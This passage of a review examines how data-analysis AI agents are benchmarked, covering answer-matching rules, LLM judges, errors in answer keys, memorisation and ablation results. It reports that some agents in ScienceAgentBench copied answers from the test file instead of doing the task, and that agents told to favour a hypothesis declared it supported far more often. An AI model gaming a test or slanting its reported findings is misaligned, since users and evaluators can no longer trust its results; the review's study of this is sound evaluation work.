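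Some of the programs also allow small differences in spelling. They count the single-character changes needed to turn the reply into the correct answer, and accept the reply if the count is below a threshold, which averages a fifth of the answer's length. An agent can therefore leave "VOO" off the fund name "Vanguard S&P 500 ETF VOO". The same allowance could accept a wrong identification number, where changing one digit gives a different item, but each question has its own program, so the allowance can be left out for those answers. Two of the researchers tested every program.

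**A reply that contains the right answer passes even if it also contains wrong ones.** "4,200, or possibly 8,400" would count as correct, although the user has no way to choose between the two numbers. Ma and colleagues accept this because a program can't reliably detect extra false statements. People or a language model would have to check for them, but the study ran 4,680 trials, which is a lot for people to read, and a language model might judge the same reply inconsistently.

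The rule can only raise the scores, but Ma and colleagues do not report how many accepted replies also contained wrong answers, so the size of the increase is unclear. LongDA avoids this problem by making the agent submit its answer separately from its explanation.

The treatment of lists shows how much the rules differ. KramaBench scores a list by *F1*, which combines precision, the share of the agent's items that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items that the agent found:

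F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is a list of four towns. An agent that names three of them and no others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, so its F1 is 0.86. The Data Agent Benchmark would mark its answer wrong. An agent that names all four and 20 other towns has an F1 of only 0.29, but that benchmark would mark its answer right. On DataSpace, where even an extra column makes a table wrong, both agents would fail.

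### Several attempts at one question

From each agent's five attempts at a question, Ma and colleagues calculated *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n attempts were right, the formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only wrong answers.

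Suppose an agent attempts the county question five times. It gives the correct answer, 4,200, twice, and answers 8,400, 2,800 and 1,850 once each. With n = 5 and c = 2, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts, and only one consists entirely of wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

Pass@3 is useful to a programmer who can test three versions of a program and keep the one that works. Someone who asks how many people the county vaccinated usually can't check the answers this way. If they pick one of three answers at random, their chance of being right is 0.4, the same as with a single answer.

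They could instead choose the most common answer, but this helps only if the agent's mistakes vary. In the example, it would raise the chance of being right from 0.4 to 0.5 (choosing at random when all three answers differ). If the agent had double-counted in all three wrong attempts and answered 8,400 each time, the chance would fall to 0.3.

If an agent listed three candidate answers in one reply, the Data Agent Benchmark's rule would in effect turn its pass@1 score, which is meant to measure single attempts, into a pass@3 score.

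Repeated attempts on this benchmark would help only moderately, even if the user could always recognise the right answer. Ma and colleagues ran three models in one shared harness. Allowing five attempts instead of one, and counting a question as correct if any attempt was right, raised each model's average score across datasets by 14 or 15 percentage points, to 75% at most.

### Language models as judges

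An *LLM judge* is a language model used to grade answers that are hard to compare using fixed rules. Its reliability depends on what it has to compare.

#### Short answers with a key

To test OGD4All, the system for Zurich's open data, Siebenmann and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each reply with a correct answer. This was an easy comparison because the correct answer was usually just a number, a name or a place. They chose a language model as the judge because models phrase their answers in many ways. In preliminary tests, it handled this variation better than a search for the correct text or a comparison that allowed small spelling differences.

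The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o's grades agreed with human grades. This matters more than usual because the scores are so high. GPT-4.1 scored 98.2%, or three wrong answers out of 169. If GPT-4o misgraded one reply in 50, it would also make about three mistakes. The result is good evidence that GPT-4.1 usually answered these questions correctly, but not that its accuracy was 98% rather than 96%. One person could check the grades by marking all 169 replies in a few hours.

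A judge can also be stricter than a numerical rule. One question asks what percentage of Zurich's public parking spaces are for disabled people, to two decimal places. GPT-4.1's answer was consistently a little off because the datasets it used overlap, and Siebenmann and colleagues count it as an error. It could well have fallen within LongDA's tolerance.

#### Reports without a key

In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) gave their judge a much harder task, because it had to score reports without correct answers to compare them with. Their system has separate agents to clarify a question, find a dataset on a portal such as data.gov, analyse it and write a report. They tested it on 50 questions, such as which area in Washington has the most electric cars. The judge scored each report from 1 to 10 on factual consistency, completeness, relevance and coherence, and the overall score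 is the average of the four.

"Factual consistency" here means that the report doesn't contradict itself and that the evidence it presents supports its claims. A report that gave 8,400 vaccinations throughout could score well on this. As an illustration, Montazeri and colleagues print a short program that calculates the rate of high blood pressure by dividing the number of adults with the condition by the number of adults in the file. On survey microdata, this calculation would ignore the weights, but the resulting report could still be consistent, complete, relevant and coherent.

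Averaging the criteria makes the problem worse. A report that scored 1 out of 10 for factual consistency and 10 for everything else would average 7.75, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 7.2.

The judge's ranking is also hard to reconcile with results from tests that have an answer key. The judge ranked GPT-OSS-120B first of five models, with scores of 8.2 overall and 9.2 for coherence. On LongDA, the same model matched only 12% of the published figures, the lowest of the 11 configurations. In OGD4All, it got fewer than 70% of answers right, well behind the best model. This suggests that the model is better at writing convincing reports than at getting the numbers right, but it doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, because the tasks and harnesses differ.

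To support their method, Montazeri and colleagues cite research on chatbots in which language models' ratings correlated strongly with people's. They do not report such a check on their own reports. Evidence about chatbot replies doesn't transfer easily to data analysis, because a person reading a report, like the model, can't tell whether its main figure is right without redoing the analysis. Agreement between the model's ratings and such readers' would show that both rated the same reports highly, not that the reports were correct.

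The judge scores are more useful for comparing versions of the same system. Montazeri and colleagues removed one agent at a time and had the judge choose between the reports produced with and without it, shown in random order so that a preference for the first report wouldn't favour either version. Removing the agent that finds data or the one that analyses it often left a report with no meaningful content, which a judge can recognise without an answer key.

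#### Charts

DataGovBench uses language models to judge charts because two correct charts can differ in colours, labels and layout. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) receive the agent's chart, a correct chart and the code for both. The agent's chart passes if at least three of the models accept it.

Requiring three votes protects better against accepting bad charts than against rejecting good ones. If each judge erred on one chart in ten, independently of the others, a bad chart would pass about 0.4% of the time. A good one would fail about 5% of the time, because two mistaken votes are enough to reject it. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because the judges come from only two companies, and models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

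Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also tested as models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no model from its company on the panel. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished ahead of Claude by a single question set, so the judges could have decided that result if they slightly favoured charts made by themselves or related models.

Hasegawa and colleagues checked the panel's agreement with people only on the scores for written findings, not on charts. Some of the judgements about charts could also be debatable. The chart errors they found in Gemini's answers usually involved the range of an axis, such as a timeline that didn't match the period in the question. Readers might disagree about whether two extra years make a chart misleading.

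#### How much credit agents lose to scoring

The OGDA harness's failures on KramaBench give some idea of how often agents lose credit because of scoring. Zhang and colleagues examined the questions on which the harness got less than full credit. In 68% of them, the agent made a substantive mistake, most often misinterpreting the question. In the other 32%, its answer was right or nearly right but had the wrong unit, rounding or form, or the scorer or answer key was at fault.

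On DiscoveryBench, the share that was right or nearly right was 69%. This fits the difference in scoring. A rule grades 94 of KramaBench's 104 answers and a judge grades the other ten, so even a judge that was always wrong could change the total by at most 9.6 percentage points. On DiscoveryBench, a judge grades every task by deciding whether two sentences describe the same finding.

The 69% is probably somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues were classifying their own system's failures, so they had a reason to blame the scoring, although they required concrete evidence before doing so. Calling an answer with the wrong unit "nearly right" also understates how serious the error is for a user.

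### Grading the steps instead of the result

All of these rules apply only to the answer the agent reports, not to how it got there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LongDA does not measure the quality of an agent's intermediate work, such as how its code handles unusual cases. KramaBench scores this work separately with a *pipeline score*. People listed the key steps for each task, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent's code covers each one. A task's score is the share of steps covered, and the overall score is the average across tasks.

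For the longer version of the county table, the list might have four steps: read the dates day first, remove the commas, keep the April rows and leave out the "total" rows. An agent that forgot the last step would report 8,400 and get a pipeline score of 75%. Another agent might add the separate columns for women and men in the original file and correctly report 4,200. It would not need to leave out any total rows, so a strict judge would also give it 75%.

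The two kinds of score can rank systems quite differently. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna on KramaBench in six harnesses:

| Harness | Answer score | Pipeline score |
|---|---|---|
| OGDA | 53.0% | 46.4% |
| DatawiseAgent | 49.7% | 48.3% |
| DS-STAR | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Data Interpreter | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| smolagents | 44.1% | 39.0% |
| Reflexion | 40.7% | 43.8% |

DS-STAR had the third-highest answer score but the lowest pipeline score. Reflexion, in which the agent criticises its own attempt before trying again, had the lowest answer score but covered more of the steps than DS-STAR.

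An agent can work well and still get a low pipeline score. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OGDA scored 23 percentage points higher on answers than on pipeline steps. If a right answer required every listed step, the average score for steps could hardly be lower than the average for answers. Many right answers must have come from code that the judge marked as missing at least one step. Either the agents found other valid methods or the judge overlooked some steps.

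Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests. The best system scored 55% on answers, while leading models identified at most 42% of the important steps and could fully implement only 20% of individual steps. These figures come from different kinds of test, so they are not directly comparable, but they also suggest that step scores understate what agents can do.

The pipeline score also relies on an LLM judge for every task, and in the OGDA study that judge was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the three models being tested. The answer score is the better choice for a user who wants a single figure.

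The steps matter more to someone who plans to run the same code again. Suppose the county had given all its April vaccinations on 4 April, recorded in the file as 04/04/2025. Code that read the month first would still get the right total. If the clinics opened on 3 April the following year, the same code would count that day's vaccinations in March.

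## How far can the ground truth be trusted?

A benchmark marks an agent wrong whenever its answer differs from the answer key, even if the mistake is in the key. Suppose the person who wrote the key for the county vaccination question forgot to exclude the "total" rows, so the ground truth is 8,400 instead of 4,200. An agent that correctly answered 4,200 would fail, and one that made the same mistake would pass.

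### Faults in database benchmarks

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) audited two benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a database query. It found faults in 263 of the 498 tasks in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks that have a public reference query (62.8%).

They built an agent on OpenAI's o3 that runs test queries on the database to check each reference query, then reports any fault it suspects. Two of the researchers independently checked every report, and all four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. They then looked for the same mistakes in other tasks on the same database, and for BIRD they added the faults from an earlier human audit. A task counted as faulty if it had at least one of these four problems:

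| Problem | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | The question excludes the boundary values, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data | The query counts school districts as schools | 152 | 44 |
| The task relies on a wrong fact | The task treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
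| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean either of two columns | 78 | 18 |

Some tasks have several problems, so the columns add up to more than 263 and 76.

Agents also make many of these mistakes, such as missing filters, joins that repeat rows and numbers left as text. One Spider task is about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The database function takes the longitude first, but the reference query gives the latitude first and searches in Ukraine. The task therefore fails an agent that puts the coordinates in the right order.

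The error rates are above half, but the share of wrong answers in the keys may be smaller. An ambiguous question counts as faulty even if the key contains one of its defensible answers, and a faulty query can still return the right result. For example, one BIRD query looks for the slowest lap in a race by sorting the times as text, which happened to give the right answer on the existing data. However, people reviewed only the tasks that the agent flagged or that resembled known faults, so they may have missed other faults. Spider's developers updated their reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and colleagues audited, so its current error rate may be lower.

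To see how much the faults affect scores, Jin and colleagues took a random sample of 100 tasks from BIRD's larger development set, corrected the 48 that had faults, and ran 16 open-source agents on both versions. On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 changed from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 percentage points. The agent CHESS gained most, going from 62% to 81%. Four agents did worse after the corrections. One of them, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit for two tasks because it had counted duplicate rows, the same error as in the original answer key.

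The rankings also changed. CHESS rose from seventh to a tie for first, while the agents previously first and second fell to seventh and eleventh. GSR dropped from fourth to thirteenth even though its score rose slightly, because other agents gained more. The rank correlation between the original and corrected versions was 0.32. However, each task in a sample of 100 is worth one percentage point, so agents with similar scores can easily change places. The sample is better evidence that the faults lowered most agents' scores than that any particular agent's new rank is accurate.

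### Using language models to find faults

Checking a benchmark by hand is slow and often requires specialists. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that uses a language model for the first check. For each task, the model receives the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring program and a description of the software environment. It works out what the task requires, checks each part against the others, merges findings with the same cause, and reports the results with the supporting lines of code. BenchGuard can also show the model an agent's attempt, which may reveal a valid approach that the scoring program would reject. People then decide which findings are real.

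Tu and colleagues tried it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that nine subject specialists had helped to validate. They found 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. BenchGuard divides faults into four categories with 14 subcategories:

| Category | What can be wrong | Confirmed faults | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The reference solution uses the wrong method, data or format | 4 | The solution calculates the wrong deforestation rate |
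| Evaluation | The scoring program checks the wrong thing or rejects valid answers | 1 | The task asks for chemical codes, but the program looks for drug names |
| Instruction | The instructions are incomplete, contradictory or impossible to follow | 7 | The instructions name one data file, but the solution uses another |
| Environment | Software is missing, or a file path or resource limit is wrong | 0 | |

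Most of the faults are classified under instructions, partly because BenchGuard's rules require the model to put a fault there when it could belong to either the instructions or the reference solution.

The audit itself found the 12 faults, so they can't be used to estimate how many others it missed. BIXBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics tasks, is a better test because specialists had independently revised 17 of a set of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 faults. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of them, and five models together found 20, at a cost of less than $15.

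The five models also produced 383 findings for those 50 tasks, many of them duplicates or minor concerns. Tu and colleagues sorted through the 272 that matched none of the specialists' revisions in less than an hour and identified five groups of likely faults. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models detected this problem, which the specialists had missed. The specialists may have known why the samples were unsuitable and not realised that an agent could not know.

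#### Data-analysis benchmarks

A larger audit includes *DABstep* (2025), a data-analysis benchmark with 450 questions about financial data. Many of these take several steps and more than one file to answer. The best model in early 2025, o4-mini, got 14.6% of the hard questions right, and Nie and colleagues measured 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. A fault was major if even an expert could not tell from the instructions what the task required, or if the scoring was badly wrong. On DABstep, the model flagged major faults in 120 of the 450 tasks and only minor ones in another 107, about half of the benchmark in total.

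Not all of these faults are real. When people checked 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the rates for DABstep were similar, roughly 90 to 110 of the 120 tasks would have a major fault.

In a separate audit, the model could also read the records of agents' attempts. Leaving out the tasks it flagged raised scores on DABstep by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Some of this increase may be unrelated to faults. Questions with many conditions are harder to word clearly and harder to answer, so removing them would raise scores even if every answer in the key were right.

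Nie and colleagues reviewed the InfiAgent-DABench and QRData questions by hand before using them. One InfiAgent-DABench question asks whether vaccination rates differed significantly between countries that used different vaccines, and requires a p-value. The answer key contains only "no", so the agent's p-value can't be checked. A QRData question offers two identical options, both claiming that pain in the left tibia causes pain in the left tibia. Nie and colleagues removed both questions.

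No one seems to have published an independent audit of KramaBench. An audit could sensibly start with the archaeology and astronomy tasks, where the three strongest models had identical scores.

### Where the answers come from

Some benchmarks take their answers from official reports or research papers, so the people who built the benchmark can't have miscalculated them. But an agent with the public data may be unable to reproduce a published figure. A statistical office may have revised the data since it published the report, or calculated the figure from a fuller internal file. For example, the public NHANES file records everyone over 80 as 80, so an average age calculated from it would be slightly lower than one based on people's real ages.

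A published paper may also leave out steps that affect its results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, to reproduce 72 results from a 2014 paper by Brady and Finnigan. That paper used survey data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Given the data and a description of the methods but not the original code, Claude Code matched the direction and statistical significance of 69% of the results, and Codex matched 78%. Each agent matched all the printed figures exactly for about 1% of results or fewer.

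Both agents reproduced the numbers when they had the original code. The paper and its supplement omit four choices made in the code, such as how to treat 999,996, which means "no answer" in one of the income columns. These choices could change an agent's sample by up to about 1,000 people. The paper also has a misprint: one result is marked with two significance stars when the legend allows only one. A benchmark that required exact matches to this table would fail nearly every attempt made without the code, including many that reached the paper's conclusion.

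Other benchmarks, such as DataGovBench, use answers from code that models wrote and people checked. The code shows exactly how each answer was reached, and it runs on the same public files that the agent receives. However, a reviewer may accept plausible code that contains a subtle mistake, and the agents under test may make the same mistake if they resemble the model that wrote the code. Even careful checking doesn't guarantee a reliable answer key. Jin and colleagues found faults in most of the Spider 2.0 tasks they could check, although the share of tasks its developers corrected had fallen from 45% in a first round of review to 5% in a second.

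Statisticians or other specialists can write the reference analysis, as Mathematica did for its 35 survey questions. They are more likely to choose a valid method, but they may make choices that seem obvious to them and that the question doesn't mention. One BIXBench task asks which genes differ in activity between patients with a disease and a comparison group. The reference analysis adjusts for sex, which the question doesn't ask for. An agent that didn't adjust for sex would get a different answer, and it would be hard to call that an error.

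In the Data Agent Benchmark, Ma and colleagues avoided the problem of interpreting messy data by calculating the answers before they damaged the data. They also left out open-ended questions, such as why sales are falling, because these have no single stable answer. However, the damage could remove information an agent needs. For example, if GPT-4o left out a date it was supposed to add to a sentence, no agent could recover that date. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each dataset, which should catch some of these cases.

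### Questions with several defensible answers

A question can have more than one right answer even if the data and the key contain no mistakes. Suppose a user asks, "What is the unemployment rate among young people?" and the latest figures for an invented country, in thousands, are for July:

| Age | Employed | Unemployed | All people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 240 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 20–24 | 630 | 70 | 1,000 |
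| 25–29 | 855 | 45 | 1,000 |

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force (the employed plus the unemployed). For ages 15 to 24, it is 130 / 1,000, or 13%. If "young" includes people up to 29, it is 175 / 1,900, or 9.2%.

The period matters as well. Many school leavers start looking for work in July, so unemployment among young people might normally be 2 percentage points above its underlying level in that month. *Seasonal adjustment* removes this regular pattern and would give 11% for ages 15 to 24. The unadjusted average over the past 12 months might be 12%. All of these are reasonable answers:

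| Interpretation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ages 15–24, July, not adjusted | 13.0% |
| Ages 15–24, average of the past 12 months | 12.0% |
| Ages 15–24, July, seasonally adjusted | 11.0% |
| Ages 15–29, July, not adjusted | 9.2% |

If the answer key contained 13.0%, a tolerance of 5% would reject the other three defensible answers. An answer of 6.5%, however, would be wrong. It comes from dividing the 130,000 unemployed people by all 2 million people aged 15 to 24, which gives the unemployed share of young people rather than their unemployment rate.

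#### The study with 73 research teams

Research questions usually leave even more choices open. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used the same international survey data but chose their own measures, countries and statistical models. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

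Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data had two main measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas such as jobs, pensions and housing. Immigration could reduce support for housing policy and have no effect on support for pensions, so two teams with different results need not disagree. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to see what happens when researchers receive a hypothesis and suitable data, as researchers often do, and did not set out to find the best test of the hypothesis.

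Engzell's point weakens the study as evidence that social scientists can't agree on the facts, but makes it more relevant to benchmarks, because a question that sounds like one hypothesis can contain a dozen. No single number could be the ground truth for the question the teams received, so a benchmark would have to specify at least the measure of immigration, the policy, the countries and the years.

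#### Repeating the study with agents

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code and Codex, ran each 20 times independently, and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams. An estimate shows no clear effect if its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| | Human teams | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
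| No clear effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Immigration reduces support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Immigration increases support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Concluded that the hypothesis was supported | 8 of 72 (all teams) | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The agents and the human teams mostly reached the same conclusion, although no agent used exactly the same statistical model as any human team. The agents' estimates also varied, so an agent that reported only one could have found an effect in either direction.

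The same estimates can also support different conclusions. In another test, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code seldom loosened a rule it had set. More often, it never stated what would count as support. A benchmark question about whether the data support a hypothesis therefore needs a decision rule, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant.

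Agents disagreed more in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), where they tested a fixed hypothesis on each of three datasets and separate runs often reached opposite conclusions. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86% of the reports passed a check by another AI system, and even among these, conclusions varied with the model and its assigned persona, so bad analyses don't fully explain the disagreement.

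In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude agents analysed the same New York Stock Exchange trading records and reached opposite answers depending on how they measured trading volume. Those that measured it in dollars found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year. Both results can be true. For example, if traders exchange 100 shares at $10 one year and 90 shares at $12 the next, the number of shares falls by 10% but their value rises by 8%, from $1,000 to $1,080.

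Repeating a question does not always reveal such a choice. All 50 agents that used Claude Opus measured the market's efficiency with one kind of statistic (variance ratios), while 87% of the 100 that used Claude Sonnet chose another (autocorrelation). Someone who ran only Opus would see complete agreement on the method and might conclude that it was the only reasonable one.

A single human analyst is not a perfect standard. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that code from six models gave varying results even with identical settings, and that the results could differ from a human analyst's. Several approaches may be valid for the same task, so some runs that differed from the analyst's could have been just as good.

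### Right answers without any analysis

An agent can also get the right answer without analysing the data. Official figures such as unemployment rates appear in press releases and news articles, so a model may have learned them in training, and an agent with web access can look them up. A correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the agent would analyse a file whose results nobody has published. It may still be good enough for someone who only wants the figure, though it could be out of date.

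LongDA withholds the publication that contains the answers, and the Data Agent Benchmark turns off network access. These measures stop the agent from looking up answers during the test, but the model may already have learned them in training. Alizadeh and colleagues let their agents search the web without restriction, as the human teams could. Both the 2014 paper and the results of the 73 teams were already public, so the agents may have known or found out what others had concluded. Their agreement with the human teams is therefore weaker evidence that their analysis was sound.

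Another approach is to run the test without the data, as Mathematica did. When Nie and colleagues withheld the DiscoveryBench files, accuracy fell by only 44.4%, so models kept more than half of their score. They may have remembered the answers, but some questions practically state the answer, and models can also use general knowledge or guess between a few options.

Nie and colleagues filtered the benchmarks in their collection by having five models try each question without the files and removing any question that at least three got right. After QRData was filtered this way, every model's accuracy was lower on the remaining questions, by up to about 21% in relative terms.

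The filter can remove a good question by chance. If five models guessed independently on a question with three options, at least three of them would be right about one time in five. The filter also keeps questions where memory helps but doesn't give the whole answer.

Agents can also find the answers in the benchmark's files. During early work on *ScienceAgentBench* (2024), some agents that were supposed to train a predictive model instead copied the correct answers from the test file. The benchmark's creators replaced those answers with dummy values such as −1, so an agent that copies them now fails.

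A published benchmark's questions and answers may also end up in the training data of later models. Keeping the answers secret, as DABstep does, reduces this risk but makes them harder for outsiders to check. Jin and colleagues could audit only the 121 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 tasks that have public reference queries. The other 426 may be just as faulty.

A test can separate analysis from memory more directly by changing the data. Suppose news reports had given the county's true figure of 4,200 vaccinations. A test designer could add 100 women to North's count for 3 April and raise the total to match. An agent that analysed the file would answer 4,300, and one that relied on memory would answer 4,200.

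## What reduces the errors?

Error labels show roughly where an agent went wrong, but not what would have prevented the mistake. Researchers can test this more directly with an *ablation*, in which they run the same agent on the same questions with one component added or removed, then compare the scores. A question with a faulty answer key usually counts against both versions, so the difference between the scores can be informative even if neither score measures accuracy well.

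### Summaries of the data

Hasegawa and colleagues built up their agent for DataGovBench one component at a time. These are the shares of question sets that two models got fully right:

| What the model had | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First ten rows of each table | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Ten rows and a list of columns | 30.8% | 24.4% |
| Up to 200 rows and a list of columns | 27.5% | 23.2% |
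| A summary of each column | 36.0% | 25.7% |
| Summary and a review of the result | 37.9% | 26.7% |
| Summary, review and repair of failed code | 39.3% | 27.0% |

The list of columns gives each column's name, data type and numbers of missing and distinct values. It made almost no difference, probably because ten rows already show the names and most of the types.

Extra rows lowered accuracy. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to pick out the important information from so many values. The extra rows also add little new information about a large table. Two hundred rows are about 0.1% of an average DataGovBench table, and in a file sorted by date they might all come from the same week.

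The summary is short but covers the whole table. It sorts columns into 11 types and describes each type differently. For a column of numbers with units, for example, it gives ten random values. It also flags columns that mix text and numbers. One table from a field study of e-bikes has 408,363 rows, but its summary needs only 21 entries, one for each column. The summary shows that participant numbers run from 1 to 37, so a model can tell that a few dozen riders produced all the readings and that averaging the age column would not give the riders' average age. A model given only the first ten rows might miss this, because those rows could all come from one rider.

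The review step checks for bad output, such as an empty chart, and the repair step fixes code that crashed. Each allows up to three revisions. Review raised Gemini's score by about four question sets and repair by about three, though these gains could be partly chance. The small gain from repair fits the evidence that most wrong answers come from code that runs without crashing. However, Hasegawa and colleagues added repair last, so it could fix only the failures that the other components had left.

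Newer models also benefit from prepared summaries. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) planted patterns in public tables of 1,000 rows and asked six models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find them. One pattern was a column whose effect on the outcome peaked at a middle value. The models got 64.6% of the questions right with Python alone and 76.7% when they also had summaries of the data and fitted estimates of how each column affected the outcome.

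Almost all of this gain came from questions about such effects, where accuracy rose from 41.9% to 68.0%. On questions about faults in the data, such as a category that really means "missing", accuracy stayed at about 84%. The fitted estimates do part of the analysis for the model, so a better description of the data does not explain the whole gain. Jia and colleagues were also testing their own tool.

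### Python or SQL

The programming language an agent uses can affect its score more than a column summary does. On DataGovBench's text questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both scored less than half as much with SQL as with Python (14.5% against 30.3% for GPT-4o), although they had the column summary in both cases. Their SQL more often contained syntax errors or named the wrong column.

A syntax error produces a message, so a harness that lets the model repair its queries might close part of the gap. Agents can also combine languages. On the Data Agent Benchmark, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large Python program that queried the databases and then processed the results.

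### Access to the documentation

When Li and colleagues removed keyword search, GPT-5's match rate on LongDA fell by 11 points, mainly because the share of questions with a valid answer fell from 91% to 80%. The share with a valid but wrong answer stayed at about 22%. Keyword search helped GPT-5 answer more questions, but it didn't reduce the number of wrong answers.

GPT-5 could still read pages directly and use another tool, which ranks passages by how well their words match a query. Li and colleagues removed that ranking tool from two other models, with little effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 53% to 54% and Qwen3-Coder from 23% to 22%. Qwen3-Coder had used the tool only 15 times in the benchmark, so removing it could have little effect. No model lost both tools, so the test doesn't show how agents would do without any search.

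GPT-5's high reasoning setting, which did not improve its match rate, led it to make 40% more searches and take 60% longer.

### Warnings about faulty data

Removing the Data Agent Benchmark's hints about damaged data, or its description of the databases as well, had a modest effect on the average scores:

| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
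| Description and hints | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Description only | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| Neither | 43% | 55% | 47% |

The hints helped only Gemini. They apply to a whole dataset, so they can mislead an agent on a question that the damage doesn't affect. One agent discarded a correct answer about sales records because of a hint, but answered correctly in two of five attempts without the hints. A warning attached to the affected column might avoid this problem, but Ma and colleagues did not test one.

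Agents without hints missed the altered award numbers in the federal spending data. The hints made them explore this data much more, raising Claude's average from 39.4 to 53.5 tool calls per attempt and Gemini's from 22.7 to 48.9. Even so, no agent got more than half of the spending questions right. Ma and colleagues had altered the award numbers in many ways, so no simple rule could restore them all.

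The models in SleuthBench found about 84% of the planted faults, but they were asked about a fault. Agents may be able to find many problems in data but not look for them unless prompted. The two tests used different models and data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Removing the description as well as the hints lowered accuracy by another 7 points for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.5 and 1 for Gemini. This is one of the few measurements of how much metadata helps an agent. The effect is small partly because the agents made up for the missing description by using more tool calls to explore the databases. Exploration can recover a list of tables and columns but not the meaning of a code, such as a 9 that stands for "refused to answer" in a survey column, so the effect would probably be larger for files full of such codes.

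### A map that the agent must use

Some of the larger gains come from changing how the agent works. The OGDA harness prepares a map of a collection of files before any questions arrive. A model groups files that have the same layout, describes what each column means, and links columns that hold the same kind of information under different names. A separate verifier agent tests these claims against the data. The harness also stores short lessons, such as where a file doesn't match its documentation. To answer a question, the agent searches the map, and if the map describes a file, the agent must read that description before opening the file.

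Zhang and colleagues compared OGDA with a plain agent, smolagents, on the 104 KramaBench tasks in November 2026:

| Model | Score, plain agent | Score, OGDA | Tasks answered, plain agent | Tasks answered, OGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.4% | 73.0% | 90 | 103 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 68.5% | 101 | 103 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 44.1% | 53.0% | 104 | 104 |

DeepSeek's gain of 16.6 points is the largest, but part of it may come from answering more tasks. The plain agent left 14 tasks unanswered, and OGDA left one. If OGDA got the 13 extra tasks right at its usual rate of 73%, they would account for about 9 points of the gain. GPT-6-Luna answered every task in both harnesses, so its gain of about 9 points is better evidence that OGDA makes the answers themselves more accurate.

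Zhang and colleagues then changed parts of the system, using DeepSeek:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 73.0% |
| No stored lessons | 69.9% |
| No links between columns in different files | 68.3% |
| No checks on the map's claims | 66.6% |
| Plain agent that can read the map but doesn't have to | 60.9% |
| Plain agent without a map | 56.4% |

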